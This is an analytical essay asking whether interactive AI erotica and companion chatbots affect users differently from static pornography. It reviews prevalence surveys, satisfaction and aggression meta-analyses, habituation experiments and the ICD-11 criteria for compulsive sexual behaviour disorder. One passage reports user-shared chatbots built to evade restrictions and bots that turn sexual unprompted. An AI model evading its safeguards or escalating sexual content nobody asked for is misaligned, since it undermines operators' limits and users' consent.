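# Interactive, personalised AI erotica and static pornography: do their effects differ?

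## Static pornography, interactive AI erotica and what comparing them requires

Pornography depicts sex in order to arouse its viewers or readers. Until recently, users nearly always chose from photographs, films and stories that other people had already made. Psychologists, physicians and communication scholars have studied that kind of use for about half a century. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech on request, has added a second kind of use. A user can now write a sexual scene in turns with a chatbot, generate a picture by describing it, or carry on a romance with a character that retains details from earlier conversations. Far fewer researchers have studied this second kind, which makes it tempting to apply findings about the first kind to it.

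Static pornography means sexual images, video or text that someone made in advance and that the user can select but not alter. Material ranked by a recommendation system is still static, because the ranking only changes which material the user comes across. Interactive AI erotica means sexual text, speech or images that an AI system generates in response to one user's messages. One common form is erotic role-play, in which the user and chatbot take turns writing a scene. Another is sexual exchanges with a companion chatbot, which plays a lasting character such as a friend or partner and usually remembers the user. Both terms cover only lawful material that adults use.

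### From a video library to a companion with memory

Four features account for most of the claimed difference between interactive AI erotica and static pornography. A medium is responsive if what comes next depends on what the user has just said or done. Escalation on demand means the user can make the current scene more intense by asking, without looking for a different item. Endless novelty means new material never runs out. Tailoring means fitting material to one user's stated or inferred preferences. Six familiar products can be roughly ranked by these features.

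| | Responsiveness | Escalation on demand | Endless novelty | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video library | No | No; the user must pick another video | Nearly; it holds more than anyone could watch | No; the user searches |
| Recommendation feed | Only the ranking reacts | No | Nearly | Of the selection, not the content |
| Live webcam performance | Yes, often shared with other viewers | Partly; the performer can refuse | No; performers work limited hours | Partly |
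| Image generator | To each request | Yes, within any filter | Yes | Yes, to the request |
| Erotic chat | At every turn | Yes, within any filter | Yes | Yes, within the conversation |
| Companion with memory | At every turn | Yes, within any filter | Yes | Yes, and it accumulates |

The webcam row complicates the comparison because a live performer also answers, takes requests and learns a regular's tastes, so responsiveness did not arrive with AI. Paid sexual conversation with strangers is older still, and Pearson and Curtis (2025), in *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, treat the pay-per-minute telephone line as the forerunner of role-play with chatbots. But a human performer charges money, works limited hours and can refuse a request, whereas software is available at any hour, usually costs much less, and blocks requests only where a company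 has built in a filter. If AI erotic chat turned out to affect people differently from webcams, these differences would be the first possible causes to examine.

Interactive products also work partly like a library. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, examined 376 sexually explicit or otherwise adult-labelled chatbots on FlowGPT, a site where people share chatbots they have customised. They sorted the chatbots into role-play characters, story generators, image generators and bots that their creators had set up to evade restrictions. The chatbots were made by 190 people and averaged some 70,000 conversations each, after the team excluded any with fewer than 1,000. A visitor therefore starts much as on a video site, by browsing other people's work, but then has to write something to get any material.

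Chatbots also don't always produce erotica on demand. Some of the FlowGPT chatbots produced explicit material even though the user had not written an erotic prompt. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* reports a similar complaint from users of Character.AI, a large platform for chatbot characters, who said that some bots turned sexual too quickly and spoiled a carefully built story. Either the user or the chatbot can therefore make a scene more intense, which is not possible with a video.

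### How many adults use it

Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary widely with the wording of the question, and most of this use is not sexual. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people, reported that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. Three months later, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reported that 35% of US adults had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. A British survey cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) produced a figure of 71%, but it asked about companions and chatbots together.

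Fewer people report sexual uses of AI. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that makes up 27% of internet-using adults. Of those surveyed, 9% used it for sexual chat or role-play (11% of the men and 5% of the women), which is about 2.4% of internet-using adults. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, a market-research poll of 2,000 adults, found that 11% had had such a conversation and 12% had been aroused by a conversation with AI. Flirting can be much milder than sexual role-play, which probably explains much of the gap. The figure for a more concrete question falls in between. PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* describes a US study in which 7% had masturbated during a chat with a simulated romantic partner.

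Sexual use of AI varies more by age than by country. For *Prevalence of AI-Supported Sexual Activities Among Adults in Germany*, Döring, Mikhailova and Mohseni (2026) surveyed 2,658 adults online in a national study. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend?*, 31.6% had used AI for at least one sexual purpose in the past year, a broad category. Among younger participants, 33.6% reported flirting, erotic role-play or a virtual relationship with an AI agent, compared with 5.9% of middle-aged and 2.4% of older participants. The same article reports that 8% of French adults have had erotic conversations with AI. In the American poll by Talker Research, the share fell from 27% of Generation Z to 2% of baby boomers.

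People with partners are well represented. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, written by researchers who openly favour marriage, covers Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating seriously, engaged or married. About 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and 13% said they often role-played romantically or sexually with one. A widely repeated claim that nearly 30% of adults have had a romantic relationship with an AI is less reliable. It comes from a Texas counselling service that polled 1,012 people through SurveyMonkey and had never published research before, according to Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots*.

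Probably between 2% and 12% of adults in these countries, and perhaps a quarter to a third of young adults, have had a sexual or flirtatious exchange with a chatbot. Regular use is surely rarer. Pornography use is much more common. *Do People Dream of Sex with Androids?*, a review of technology-mediated sex, cites a German sample of 3,564 people in which 66% used it.

### A new kind of influence, or a better search function

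Some researchers hold that a responsive system influences people in a new way. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, the fuller account of the survey of young couples, bases this claim on versatility, because a companion can hold an emotional conversation, play a role and create sexual content on request, a wider range than pornography offers. Interaction supports the claim better than variety does. A film plays the same way even if the viewer is bored, whereas a chatbot's next reply can use what the user's messages reveal about what held their interest. The user also takes part in the scene and helps direct it. If this claim is right, older research on persuasion or relationships may be as relevant as research on pornography.

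Sceptics can argue that AI erotica only improves on the search function of existing pornography. Visitors to a video site can already search by act, bodies and setting, and the site holds more than a lifetime's viewing. A generator closes the gap between the request and the nearest match. People also seem to use AI for familiar sexual purposes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Sexuality* (Döring, Le and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 88 publications and found people using AI for sexual information, counselling, intimacy and pornography, all areas that earlier research on online sexual activity had covered. On Character.AI, Julia Kieserman, Rosanna Bellini and their colleagues at New York University classed about 63% of nearly 1,500 popular chatbots as built for romance or intimacy. Many played the chief executives and mafia bosses of romance novels, which are static, and Kieserman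 compared the chatbots more to fan fiction, also static, than to a replacement for company.

If the search view is right, any difference in effect should vanish once researchers compare similar people who spend similar hours on similar content. If the other view is right, some difference should remain, and it should grow towards the bottom of the ladder, where systems combine conversation with memory. The search comparison fits an image generator rather well but fits a companion with memory badly, because a search can't return a character that remembers the user's bad day at work and brings it up.

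### What researchers have found about static pornography

Before applying findings about static pornography to AI erotica, it helps to know how large and how secure they are. *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (Wright, Tokunaga, Kraus and colleagues, 2017) pooled 50 studies with more than 50,000 participants. People who used more pornography reported slightly lower sexual and relationship satisfaction, with a correlation of about −0.1. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 1%. In separate analyses by sex, the link held only for men. Pornography use was not linked to satisfaction with one's own body or oneself.

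Findings on aggression conflict more. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies*, combined 22 studies from seven countries and found an average correlation of 0.28, which means that pornography consumption and sexual aggression shared about 8% of their variation. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, reviewed research dating back to the 1970s and found no good evidence of a link for non-violent pornography and a weak correlation for violent pornography. They also found that studies with better methods tended to give smaller effects. Much of the disagreement is about which studies deserve weight, and no single number can fairly summarise the evidence.

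The evidence that pornography causes sexual dysfunction is weaker than popular belief suggests. Dwulit and Rzymski (2019), in *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions*, reviewed observational studies and found little or no evidence that it causes erectile dysfunction or delayed ejaculation. The evidence for lower sexual satisfaction was stronger, though studies that followed people over time had inconsistent results. Grubbs and Gola (2019), in *Is Pornography Use Related to Erectile Functioning?*, measured both how much pornography men watched and whether they felt their use was a problem. Men who called their use problematic also reported more erectile difficulty when surveyed. The amount men watched was not consistently linked to erectile difficulty, and neither measure was linked to changes in erectile function over a year.

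Research on problematic pornography use, meaning use that is hard to control and does harm, also distinguishes how much pornography people use from whether it causes them problems. Bőthe and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic Pornography Use Across Countries, Genders, and Sexual Orientations*, surveyed 82,243 people in 42 countries and put 3.2% of them at risk on their main scale, so most users do not report losing control. The diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder has stricter criteria than such a scale. Studies of tolerance examine a separate question, whether people come to need more or stronger material to get the same effect.

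It is unclear how much pornography contributes to any of these outcomes. Unhappiness in a relationship may lead people to use pornography rather than result from it. A strong sex drive or a hostile attitude to women could also lead a man both to watch more and to behave worse, and Ferguson and Hartley concluded that existing data could not separate this self-selection from an effect of the material. Under moral incongruence, a person who thinks pornography is wrong may suffer because using it conflicts with his beliefs, whatever the material itself does. However, Wright and colleagues found the link with lower satisfaction in longitudinal surveys and experiments too, which is more than self-selection alone would predict. It seems reasonable to accept that pornography use has a small correlation with lower satisfaction, and to leave open how much of that correlation is causal.

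Papers on AI sometimes omit that caution. Pearson and Curtis suggest that satisfying chatbots might reduce people's motivation to seek real sex, "similar to some documented effects of pornography consumption", and cite Dwulit and Rzymski. But Dwulit and Rzymski reviewed observational studies, which by themselves show only associations, so their review cannot establish the causal claim about pornography that the suggestion about chatbots relies on. Pearson and Curtis also raise the opposite possibility, that role-play could help people understand their own sexuality and be more open with partners.

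### What carrying a finding over requires

Suppose some finding about static pornography is solid and causal. It still reaches AI erotica only under four conditions.

The first requirement is that the same mechanism must be at work in both. One influential account of how pornography might shape behaviour holds that viewers acquire sexual scripts (ideas of who does what and in which order), that later material activates those scripts, and that viewers apply them when the depicted behaviour looks acceptable and rewarding. In between, they rehearse the scripts through fantasy and masturbation. In erotic role-play with an AI, the user writes half of the script. This could weaken acquisition, because the user is partly supplying what he already knows, but strengthen rehearsal, because he acts the part. We cannot infer the net effect from data on pornography. Comparison with a real partner may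 also work differently. Worries about pornography have mostly concerned comparisons of bodies and sex, but in the *Simulated Soulmates* survey, 56% of young users of AI companions wished that conversations with their real partner were more like those with the AI.

The second condition is that the users be similar. Two thirds of that German sample used pornography, so its users are a fair cross-section of adults, whereas users of erotic chatbots are a young minority and may be unusual in ways that surveys have not measured. They are not necessarily the keenest consumers of pornography, either. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, an experiment on attraction to real and artificial nudes, 60% of the 633 participants who watched pornography had never come across AI-generated material, and fewer than 4% came across it often. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), the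 paper behind the New York University figures, most of the popular characters on Character.AI with a stated gender are men, and the plots borrow from romance fiction. This hints at an audience quite unlike the young men who make up the samples in many pornography studies, although the researchers counted characters, not users.

Dose is also hard to compare, because results per session or per hour don't convert neatly between pornography and AI companions. Pornography researchers usually ask how often or how long someone watches. An evening with a companion might include ten minutes of sex and two hours of talk, and some Character.AI users report spending hours a day on the platform. Pearson and Curtis quote a user who came for explicit role-play and ended up with what he called a touching platonic story. Counting his whole evening as erotica would overstate the sexual dose, but counting none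 of it would ignore that he came for explicit role-play.

The fourth condition is similar displacement, meaning that both activities must replace the same things. Static pornography may take time from sleep or a partner, or it may displace little. Erotic chat can do the same, but it can also replace pornography, and a companion could replace ordinary conversation. Elon University (2026) reported that 11% of Americans who use AI socially would rather talk with it than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family. These figures measure preferences rather than lost time, but they suggest a form of displacement that has no obvious counterpart on a video site.

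If a condition fails, we have no grounds for applying conclusions about static pornography to AI erotica, whether those conclusions are reassuring or alarming. The failure does not show that AI erotica is worse.

### Two effects and the difference between them

Whether AI erotica is harmful and whether it is more harmful than static pornography are separate questions, and people often answer one with evidence for the other. The first requires comparing a person's wellbeing when using AI erotica with their wellbeing when using neither medium, while the second requires comparing it with their wellbeing when using static pornography. Both media could be equally harmful. AI erotica could also be mildly harmful and still leave somebody better off than static pornography would.

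Surveys rarely isolate any of these quantities. When a researcher compares chatbot users with everyone else, the comparison group includes many pornography viewers, so the result lies somewhere between *A* − *N* and *A* − *P* and is also affected by self-selection. The surveys that link romantic chatbot use to loneliness or depression have this problem. *N* is also hard to define, because people who use neither spend that time on something else, and the effect on a given person depends on what the new activity replaced.

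An invented example shows how large the problem is. Daniel is single and watches pornography for five hours a week. Marta watches none and spends five hours a week with her partner. Both then switch those five hours to erotic chat. We assume that the effects of each weekly hour on a 100-point life satisfaction score add up, and that an hour of pornography lowers the score by 0.2 points, an hour of erotic chat lowers it by 0.3, an hour with a partner raises it by 0.5, and an hour of idle phone scrolling leaves it unchanged.

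The chat lowers each person's score by 1.5 points compared with idle scrolling, and pornography lowers it by 1.0, so the difference between the media is half a point. Daniel's score falls by that half point, from −1.0 to −1.5. Marta uses the same product for the same number of hours, but her score falls by 4 points, from +2.5 to −1.5, which is eight times as much. Of those 4 points, 2.5 come from the missing time with her partner and 1.5 from the chat.

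If the chat were instead less harmful per hour than pornography, at −0.1 points, Daniel would gain half a point by switching, but Marta would still lose 3. A survey that averaged their results would find harm, while a company that studied only people like Daniel could truthfully report a benefit.

Time spent can also have a larger effect than the difference between media. Suppose the chat is again set at −0.3, but Daniel finds it more absorbing and spends eight hours on it, taking five from pornography and three from scrolling. He now loses 1.4 points instead of 0.5, and the extra 0.9 comes entirely from the three added hours. If responsiveness matters mainly because it keeps people in the conversation longer, a laboratory study that gave everyone twenty minutes of each medium would miss that effect.

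## Escalating pornography use: studies of novelty and tolerance

Endless novelty has the longest research record of the features that set AI erotica apart. Since at least 1970, psychologists have repeatedly shown volunteers erotic material and measured their arousal. The basic finding is habituation, a decline in response as the same stimulus is repeated. Tolerance is a larger claim, that a person needs more time, or stronger or newer material, to get the same effect. Escalation means only that someone uses more, or more intense, sexual material over time, whatever the cause. If a man watches more pornography after moving into his own flat, his use has escalated, but he may respond to it as he did before.

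### Repeating a clip and replacing it

O'Donohue and Geer (1985), in *The Habituation of Sexual Arousal*, tested 40 men with an average age of about 20. Some saw one slide repeatedly, and the others saw five in rotation. Each showing lasted a minute and was followed by a minute's rest, for up to 27 showings. A gauge recorded changes in penile circumference, and the men rated how aroused they felt after each slide. Arousal fell over the session, and fell further in the men who saw only one slide. Fatigue should have affected both groups about equally, so the extra decline points to habituation. The effect was modest, and variety accounted for around 5% of the variation in how arousal changed.

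O'Donohue and Geer also varied how explicit the slides were, expecting the more explicit ones to hold the men's interest longer. Those slides aroused the men more at first, but the men's ratings of them then fell further than their ratings of the milder slides. The gauge showed no clear difference in the rate of decline. Stronger material therefore did not protect against habituation, at least within a session.

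Two experiments using film tested whether a new stimulus restores arousal after repetition has reduced it. In *Habituation and dishabituation of male sexual arousal* (1993), 16 men watched one film segment many times or returned repeatedly to the same fantasy. In both cases, their arousal fell as they became less absorbed. A new stimulus restored it, and the original then aroused them more than it had just before the change. *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response during habituation* (2000) also measured how strongly men blinked at bursts of loud noise during the film, a response that is hard to fake. People tend to startle less while they are enjoying what they see. As one clip was repeated, arousal fell and the blinks grew stronger. A new clip reversed both changes.

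If one new clip can restore arousal within minutes, the viewer's response to the old clip had weakened but their general capacity to respond had not. These experiments alone therefore can't support the claim that pornography makes its users less responsive over months or years.

Results for women are less consistent. Laan and Everaerd (1995), in *Habituation of Female Sexual Arousal to Slides and Film*, showed 42 women the same film excerpt 21 times and found only a slight decline in genital response. In a separate test with 32 women, slides produced too little arousal for a fair test of habituation. The women who had seen one slide ten times still responded more strongly when a different slide replaced it. Their response had not fallen beforehand, so novelty can apparently raise arousal even without habituation. A later pair of studies, *The habituation of sexual responses in men and women*,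 tested 38 men and 38 women and found similar habituation in both.

Falling attention seems to be part of why arousal declines with repetition, which matters for interactive erotica because the user has to write replies. The three experiments in *Habituation of male sexual arousal* found that men became more aroused when they watched a film scene as if taking part in it than when they watched as spectators. Arousal declined with repetition either way, but it stayed fairly steady after the analysis adjusted for falling absorption. *Can Habituation of Sexual Responses be Elicited in Men and Women* similarly found that genital responses declined in a study of 36 men and women using 14 audiovisual stimuli, but that the decline disappeared after the researchers controlled for changes in attention.

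These experiments don't establish that erotic role-play, which makes the user a participant, would lose its effect more slowly than a film, since nobody in them helped write the scene. A man's arousal may also fade first and cause his mind to wander, in which case adjusting statistically for attention removes part of the effect it is supposed to explain. *The habituation of sexual responses in men and women* found that higher attention did not preclude habituation.

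Few laboratory studies cover more than one session. Laan and Everaerd mention one in which men habituated to erotic audio recordings across sessions as well as within them. The most ambitious is a 1970 experiment, described by O'Donohue and Geer, in which 23 male students each spent 90 minutes every weekday for three weeks alone with a large collection of pornography and some non-erotic material. By the eleventh session they were spending much less of their time on the pornography. Their arousal and their interest in continuing the experiment also declined.

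The students got bored and used less. The study had flaws, including an uncalibrated gauge and no statistical test of the difference in penile response between the exposed men and the nine controls. The collection was also finite, and an endless one might have held their interest longer. Still, the experiment is a reminder that people can respond to habituation by losing interest, not just by looking for something stronger.

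### The 2024 network analysis

Researchers have mostly had to rely on users' own reports to study tolerance that builds up over years. For *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use*, Ince, Albertella and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,356 American and 944 British men through two paid survey platforms. All had used internet pornography in the past year, and their average ages were 37 and 39. The team screened for problematic use, but did not diagnose it, with five questions about using pornography more than one wants, failing to cut back, struggling with strong urges, using it to cope with emotions, and continuing despite guilt. They also measured five patterns of use.

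| Pattern | What the questions covered | Scale | Average, US / UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising time | Needing "more and more pornography" for satisfaction (two questions) | 1 to 7 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| Changing genres | Moving to more "extreme" material because earlier material satisfied less | 1 to 7 | 2.5 / 2.6 |
| Binges | Frequency of sittings of two hours or more, or with several orgasms | 0 to 6 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
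| Delayed orgasm | Putting off climax to prolong the session | 1 to 5 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Tab-jumping | Switching to new material within one sitting | 1 to 5 | 3.3 / 3.3 |

Tab-jumping is quite common. Its average score is above the middle of the scale in US and UK samples whose average scores on the questions about problematic use (2.82 and 2.85 out of 10) were below the screening threshold of 4. Feeling a need for more and more pornography is much less common.

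In the network that the team drew from these answers, each question or pattern of use is a node. A line joins two nodes if their answers are still associated after the analysis accounts for all the other nodes. If men who tab-jump also tend to binge, and men who binge have trouble cutting back, then tab-jumping and trouble cutting back will correlate even if nothing links them directly. The network removes that indirect part of the correlation. Each line has a weight between −1 and 1, and the method shrinks very weak weights to zero to remove chance associations. The sum of the weights of a node's lines measures how central it is. For a pattern of use, the sum of only the lines that run to the problem questions measures how far it acts as a bridge between the two groups.

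When the team combined the five problem questions into one score, rising time spent on pornography had by far the strongest direct link to it, at 0.46 in both countries. Binges came next, at 0.06 in the US and 0.14 in the UK, and the other three patterns had even weaker direct links. Rising time was also linked to changing genres (0.39 and 0.41). Delayed orgasm was linked to tab-jumping (0.33 in both countries) and to binges (about 0.25), which makes sense because all three are features of long sessions.

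Ince and colleagues suggest that the other patterns may become a problem by leading men to spend more time on pornography. On that reading, switching tabs or changing genres does little harm unless the man also comes to need more. Tab-jumping, the study's most direct measure of novelty-seeking, had little direct connection with problematic use, which weakens the case that seeking novelty is harmful in itself.

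The result held up well when the team checked it. The American and British networks did not differ significantly. Rising time remained the most central node when the team removed the two problem questions most similar to it, and when they analysed men above and below the screening threshold separately. It was less clearly the most central when each problem question had its own node. In that analysis, using pornography more than one wants and struggling with urges were the most central in the American sample, and all five problem questions tied with rising time in the British sample.

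The way rising time was measured may also help explain why it ranked first. Both of its questions ask whether a man feels he needs more and more for satisfaction, which is close to asking whether his use is hard to control. Neither asks about hours, despite the label. A man could answer "never" if his viewing had risen from two hours a week to six and he was happy with that, or "often" if his hours had not changed in years. Rising time was also the only pattern averaged from two questions. Averaging cancels some random error, and a less noisy measure tends to show stronger links, which may explain part of its lead over tab-jumping.

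The lines have no arrowheads because each man answered only once. Needing more pornography might weaken a man's control over his use. Poor control might instead lead him to watch more, so that he tires of the material and needs more of it, or loneliness and stress might drive both. All three explanations can produce the same line with the same weight. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same men repeatedly and see whether the need for more rises before or after control slips. Even a very large single survey compares different men, so it cannot show whether one man has more trouble in the months when he needs more.

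Ince and colleagues expect tab-jumping and changing genres to matter less for live webcam shows than for recorded pornography, because a few performers working in real time can't offer as much variety. Until recently, users had to choose between a partner who responded and a nearly unlimited supply of material. Interactive AI erotica offers both, so neither recorded pornography nor webcam shows is a complete precedent for it.

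### How people describe their own escalation

Unlike a single survey, interviews can show the order of events, though only from memory. For *Males' Lived Experience with Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, Hanseder and Dantas (2023) interviewed 13 men who considered themselves addicted. The men described using pornography more and more often until the frequency levelled off and became habitual. They also described moving from mild to more shocking or novel material, which they attributed to desensitisation. The researchers recruited them through NoFap and Reboot Nation, two forums for people trying to give up pornography. Men who spend time there have probably read many accounts of desensitisation, and may have learned to tell their own histories the same way.

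Evidence from a clinical sample is more mixed. For *Online Sex Addiction* (2022), Blinka, Ševčíková and colleagues interviewed 23 Czech and Slovak men who had received treatment. Fourteen described spending more and more time on online sex, with sessions typically stretching from one hour to more than eight. Ten described moving to more intense material. Three reported no tolerance of any kind, and across the group tolerance was a weaker symptom than loss of control. The time spent did not grow indefinitely, because the men usually became satiated and stopped, often for some weeks, before going back.

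The shift to stronger material that these men described happened within long sessions and did not lastingly change their sexual preferences. Some of them also turned to cybersex by text or video chat, typically towards the end of a session, when pornography alone was no longer exciting enough. An erotic chatbot could offer that interaction without another person having to be online, but it is unclear whether it would still be more exciting than pornography to someone who started every session with it.

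Ince, Fontenelle and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, collected written accounts from 67 people, about three quarters of them male. Many moved between items to keep their arousal up. One 26-year-old man described searching for hours for the "best" item without ever being satisfied. The team found little sign that curiosity or sexual exploration drove the escalation. But they were studying people with problems and excluded 74 volunteers who had experienced no negative consequences, so they would have left out anyone who had explored widely and enjoyed it. The accounts are good evidence that escalation through tolerance happens to some people, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

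### A 2026 study of what predicts escalation

In *Crossing the Line*, De Roos and Willkomm (2026) looked for predictors of escalation in a non-clinical sample of 228 men aged 18 to 35, mostly students. Most watched fairly little pornography, with 45% watching for under an hour a week and another 35% for one to three hours. The men rated each kind of content from 0 to 4 on how often they watched it and how arousing they found it. The researchers multiplied the viewing score by 4 minus the arousal score. A man who watches something fairly often (3) and finds it moderately arousing (2) scores 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, out of a possible 16.

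People who keep watching content that barely arouses them are assumed to have become desensitised. The scores fell into five clusters of content, and two general traits predicted higher scores on the cluster centred on themes of dominance. Sexual sensation seeking, the pursuit of novel or risky sexual experiences, had a standardised coefficient of 0.21, and tolerance had one of 0.24. Men one standard deviation higher in tolerance therefore scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on this cluster, with the other factors held constant. Together, the predictors explained about 27% of the variation in scores on this cluster, but they did not reliably explain any of the variation for mainstream content.

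I would not put much weight on this as evidence about escalation.

The score comes from a single survey, so it cannot measure change over time, as de Roos and Willkomm acknowledge. It can also miss an obvious case of escalation. A man who has moved over five years from mild material to much stronger material, which he now watches constantly and finds very arousing, would score 4 × 0 = 0 for the stronger material. A man who idly watches whatever a site's front page offers could score far higher without having changed his habits. The highest average scores were for mainstream content. The link with tolerance fits the network analysis, but both studies took their tolerance questions from the same questionnaire, so they are not fully independent.

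### Does an endless supply change anything?

One argument against AI erotica is that users of static pornography keep their arousal up by moving to new items, and a generator produces new items without limit, so its users should escalate faster. Some invented numbers help to test whether the unlimited supply matters. Suppose a new item takes 30 seconds to find in a library and 10 seconds to generate. A user who did nothing but fetch items could then get 120 an hour from the library or 360 from the generator. Both are more than a session is likely to use, and the gap shrinks once the user spends time looking at the items.

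| Time spent on each item | Library items per hour | Generated items per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90 | 180 | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 24 | 28 | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 5.7 | 5.9 | 3% |

Supplying new material three times as fast would barely change how much most people see, but it would double the intake of someone who switches items every few seconds. If faster supply is harmful, the harm should appear first in people who frequently jump between tabs.

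Variety also depends less on the number of items than the argument implies. In O'Donohue and Geer's experiment, five slides were enough to slow habituation, even though the men saw each one several times. In the mathematical model in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, the response recovers more the more a new stimulus differs from the familiar one. By that logic, 360 pictures generated from nearly the same request might revive arousal less than a dozen unrelated videos. The effect of novelty can also wear off. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* restates a general rule that repeating the same interruption makes it less able to revive the response to the original stimulus.

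Some users, however, have a preferred theme with only 40 items in any library. At two minutes each plus searching time, such a user gets through all of them in 100 minutes, or two weeks at 50 minutes a week. He can then rewatch them, wait for new ones, stop, or try a neighbouring theme. A generator removes this limit, which could be bad for him because running out was one of the few things that made him stop. But running out may also have pushed him towards other genres, which a survey would have recorded as escalation. With a generator, he might watch more but stay with his original theme.

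### Faster tolerance or a shorter search

One prediction is that instant supply speeds up tolerance. People browsing static pornography have to search between exciting items, and some lose interest and close the browser. An AI generator produces new material within seconds, so its users rarely have to sit through a drop in arousal. Over some months, they might need longer sessions or stronger requests as material that once satisfied them no longer arouses them.

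The rival prediction is that a close match ends the search sooner. Much of a long session may consist of looking for something that is nearly right. If the man who spent hours hunting for the best item could describe it instead, he might finish in ten minutes. But his remark about never being satisfied suggests that his idea of the best item changes whenever he gets close to it. Many of the men Blinka and colleagues interviewed also delayed orgasm to prolong the session, and a better match gives them no reason to stop. So a shorter search seems more plausible for people who use pornography briefly and want to finish, while faster tolerance seems more plausible for the smaller group who already binge.

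Comparing users of generators with users of video sites would not settle the matter, because generators differ from video sites in both speed and how closely the material matches a request, and because people choose which to use. An experiment could vary speed and match separately by randomly assigning adult volunteers to one of four versions of a generator, either fast or slow and either closely or loosely matched to requests. Over several months, researchers would log the number and length of sessions, how many items people requested before stopping, whether the requests became more intense and, if so, whether the user or the system raised the intensity.

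If instant supply speeds tolerance, weekly time should climb every month in the two fast groups, however close the match. If a close match ends the search, the two faithful groups should request fewer items per session from the first weeks onward. Weekly totals matter as much as session length here, because people who finish sooner may also come back more often. More intense requests would not be enough to show tolerance, because curiosity also leads to them. Testing for tolerance would require showing volunteers the same few standard clips at the start and end of the study. Their response to the clips should weaken if they have developed tolerance, but stay about as strong if they are only exploring.

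## Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder in ICD-11

Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder (CSBD) is a diagnosis for people who persistently fail to control their sexual behaviour and suffer as a result. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced it in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Assembly approved in 2019. The definition of CSBD does not include tolerance, so a volunteer who developed tolerance in an experiment would not have the disorder on that ground alone. The definition also does not specify a medium, so a doctor could in principle apply it to pornography, casual sex or erotic chat with software.

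### The definition, part by part

Find-A-Code's *6C72 Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder* (2026), a page on a medical coding site, reproduces WHO's current text. The core requirement is a persistent failure to control intense, repetitive sexual urges, which leads to repetitive sexual behaviour. A strong sex drive does not meet this requirement, nor does heavy pornography use by someone who can stop. The definition sets no threshold in hours for compulsive behaviour.

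Loss of control can show in four ways, which WHO's short text offers as examples. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior*, list fuller criteria, under which a person must show at least one of them:

- Sexual activity becomes a central focus of life, to the point where the person neglects health, personal care, other interests or responsibilities.
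- The person has tried many times to control or cut down the behaviour, and failed.
- The person carries on despite adverse consequences, such as repeated break-ups or trouble at work.
- The person carries on while getting little or no satisfaction from it.

The last of these, continuing despite little or no satisfaction, separates CSBD from ordinary habituation. The students who spent three weeks with a collection of pornography in 1970 turned to other things when they grew bored, but someone with CSBD may continue despite the same boredom.

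The pattern must also last for an extended period, "e.g., 6 months or more", which leaves a clinician some room for judgement. Someone who has used a companion app compulsively for three months would not normally qualify yet. The behaviour must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, work, education or another important area. Either is enough, so a man who loses his job through compulsive use can qualify even if he isn't distressed by it.

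Finally, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval of one's own sexual urges or behaviour is not sufficient for the diagnosis. A devout man who keeps control of his behaviour and feels only guilt can't receive it, but one who has lost control still can, because some of his distress comes from that loss and its consequences.

### Impulse control disorder or addiction

ICD-11 groups CSBD with kleptomania, pyromania and other impulse control disorders. It puts gambling disorder and gaming disorder in a separate group for addictive behaviours. *Mental health professionals’ use of the ICD-11 classification of impulse control disorders* (Fuss, Keeley and colleagues, 2024) attributes CSBD's placement to insufficient evidence that it is an addiction. WHO's cautious choice leaves open whether it is one.

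Whether CSBD is an addiction also depends on the definition of addiction. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed six components that any addiction, to a drug or an activity, should have. Only some of them have a counterpart in CSBD.

| Component | What it would mean for erotic chat | Counterpart in CSBD |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Chat dominates the user's thoughts and day | Sex as a central focus of life, with neglect of other things |
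| Mood modification | The user chats to feel better or to escape | None required |
| Tolerance | The user needs longer or stronger scenes for the same effect | None |
| Withdrawal | The user feels irritable or low when unable to chat | None |
| Conflict | Chat causes trouble with other people, at work or within the user | Adverse consequences, distress or impairment |
| Relapse | The user stops and then falls back into the old pattern | Repeated failed efforts to cut down |

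A person could therefore have CSBD without being addicted in Griffiths's sense. However, the absence of tolerance and withdrawal can't be why CSBD is outside the addictions group. Gaming disorder is in that group, and as Fuss and colleagues point out, its ICD-11 requirements also omit both, because there was little evidence that they were valid or useful for diagnosis.

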